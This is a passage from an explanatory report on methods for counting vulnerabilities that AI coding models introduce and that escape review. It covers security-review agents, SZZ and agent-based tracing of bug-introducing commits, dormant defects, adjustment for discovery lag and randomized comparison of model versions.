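The results also depend on how the reviewer searches. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested AI reviewers on vulnerabilities that Airbnb had confirmed and repaired. When the reviewers saw the pull request that had introduced the vulnerability, the best, GPT-5.5, found 57% of 40 vulnerabilities. When they had to search the whole repository as it stood just before the repair, the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 69% of 49. With the margin of error, the 57% figure ranges from 42% to 72%, so samples this small can detect only large differences.

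A company's list of known errors depends partly on who looked for them. Bug bounty researchers, hired security testers and Airbnb's own engineers found the Airbnb vulnerabilities. Access-control flaws were overrepresented, which Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri attribute to how these groups search.

A team that searches harder will find more errors. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) recommends that anyone reporting AI-discovered vulnerabilities publish the number of unconfirmed candidates, accepted findings, runs and failed runs, and the total cost. Without these figures, nobody can tell whether a team found more errors in one year's code because the code had more or because the team spent more on the search.

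### Tracing bugs to the model that made them

Researchers can start from repaired bugs instead of searching old code, and work out which change introduced each one. If the project recorded which model wrote each change, they can count how many errors from each model version escaped review.

The standard method for tracing a bug to the change that introduced it is SZZ, which CRBugBench's researchers also used. It is named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. SZZ finds the change that last touched the lines a repair deleted or modified. Risse and Böhme (2026) explain in *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* that this fails when a repair only adds lines, because there are no earlier lines to trace. Repairs for missing checks often only add lines. Log injection and many of the other vulnerabilities that newer models leave behind are omissions,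 so SZZ could miss the errors that matter most for this question.

SZZ can also attribute an old error to a new model if the model only tidied the faulty line. CRBugBench's AI check for such misattributions kept 736 of 1,168 traced bugs.

AI agents now do this work much better. On repairs to the Linux kernel, Risse and Böhme scored each method from 0 to 1, combining the share of blamed changes that had introduced the bug with the share of bug-introducing changes that the method found. The original SZZ scored 0.54, the best method of 2025 scored 0.64, and their agent scored 0.81. The agent picks short pieces of text from the repair and searches the project's history for them, so it can also trace repairs that only add lines.

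The most reliable check is to reproduce the bug. For most of its vulnerabilities, SecPRBench ran the same attack on the code before the suspected change, after it, and after the repair. If the attack works only on the middle version, the change introduced the vulnerability. This takes more work than looking up lines, but much of it can run automatically.

### How long errors take to surface

Any count of repaired bugs makes recent code look more reliable than it is, because that code has had less time to fail. *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (Falessi, Ahluwalia and Di Penta, 2021) cites earlier findings that most defects in a project lay undiscovered for more than 20% of its releases. Even when the researchers ignored the newest half of the releases, more than a quarter of the faulty parts of the code looked free of defects.

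*On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (Ahluwalia, 2020) recommends leaving out the most recent releases. That works for training software to predict defects, but here it would exclude the newest models, which are the ones we want to study. It would be better to give all code the same amount of time for errors to appear, for example by counting only those found within six months of a change. This treats older and newer models equally but misses errors that take longer to appear.

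Researchers can also estimate how many errors have yet to surface. Suppose that a quarter of the escaped errors in the old model's code surface within six months and three quarters within three years. Users have found 60 errors in the old model's code after three years, and 15 in the same amount of the new model's code after six months. If the new model's errors surface at the same rate, the old model's code has 80 escaped errors (60 ÷ 0.75) and the new model's has 60 (15 ÷ 0.25). That is a 25% reduction, while the raw counts show a 75% reduction. But if the new model's errors are subtler and only 15% surface within six months, its code has 100 escaped errors, more than the old model's. Nobody can know the right percentage for a new model until its code has been in use for years.

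The time it takes to discover an error also depends on how hard people look. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI's role in vulnerability research, found that the number of public vulnerability records crediting an AI system with the discovery grew by a factor of 8.8 per year between July 2025 and September 2026. An error that would once have gone unnoticed for years may now be found in weeks, which makes recent models look worse than older ones did at the same age.

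A company could avoid much of this by using two model versions during the same months and randomly assigning each task to one of them. The same reviewers would then check both versions' changes, which would be in use for the same length of time and searched for bugs in the same way. Some people would still know which version wrote the code, and subtle errors would still take longer to surface. But the company would be comparing the models on the same kind of work, and it could keep counting escaped errors for as long as the code stays in use.
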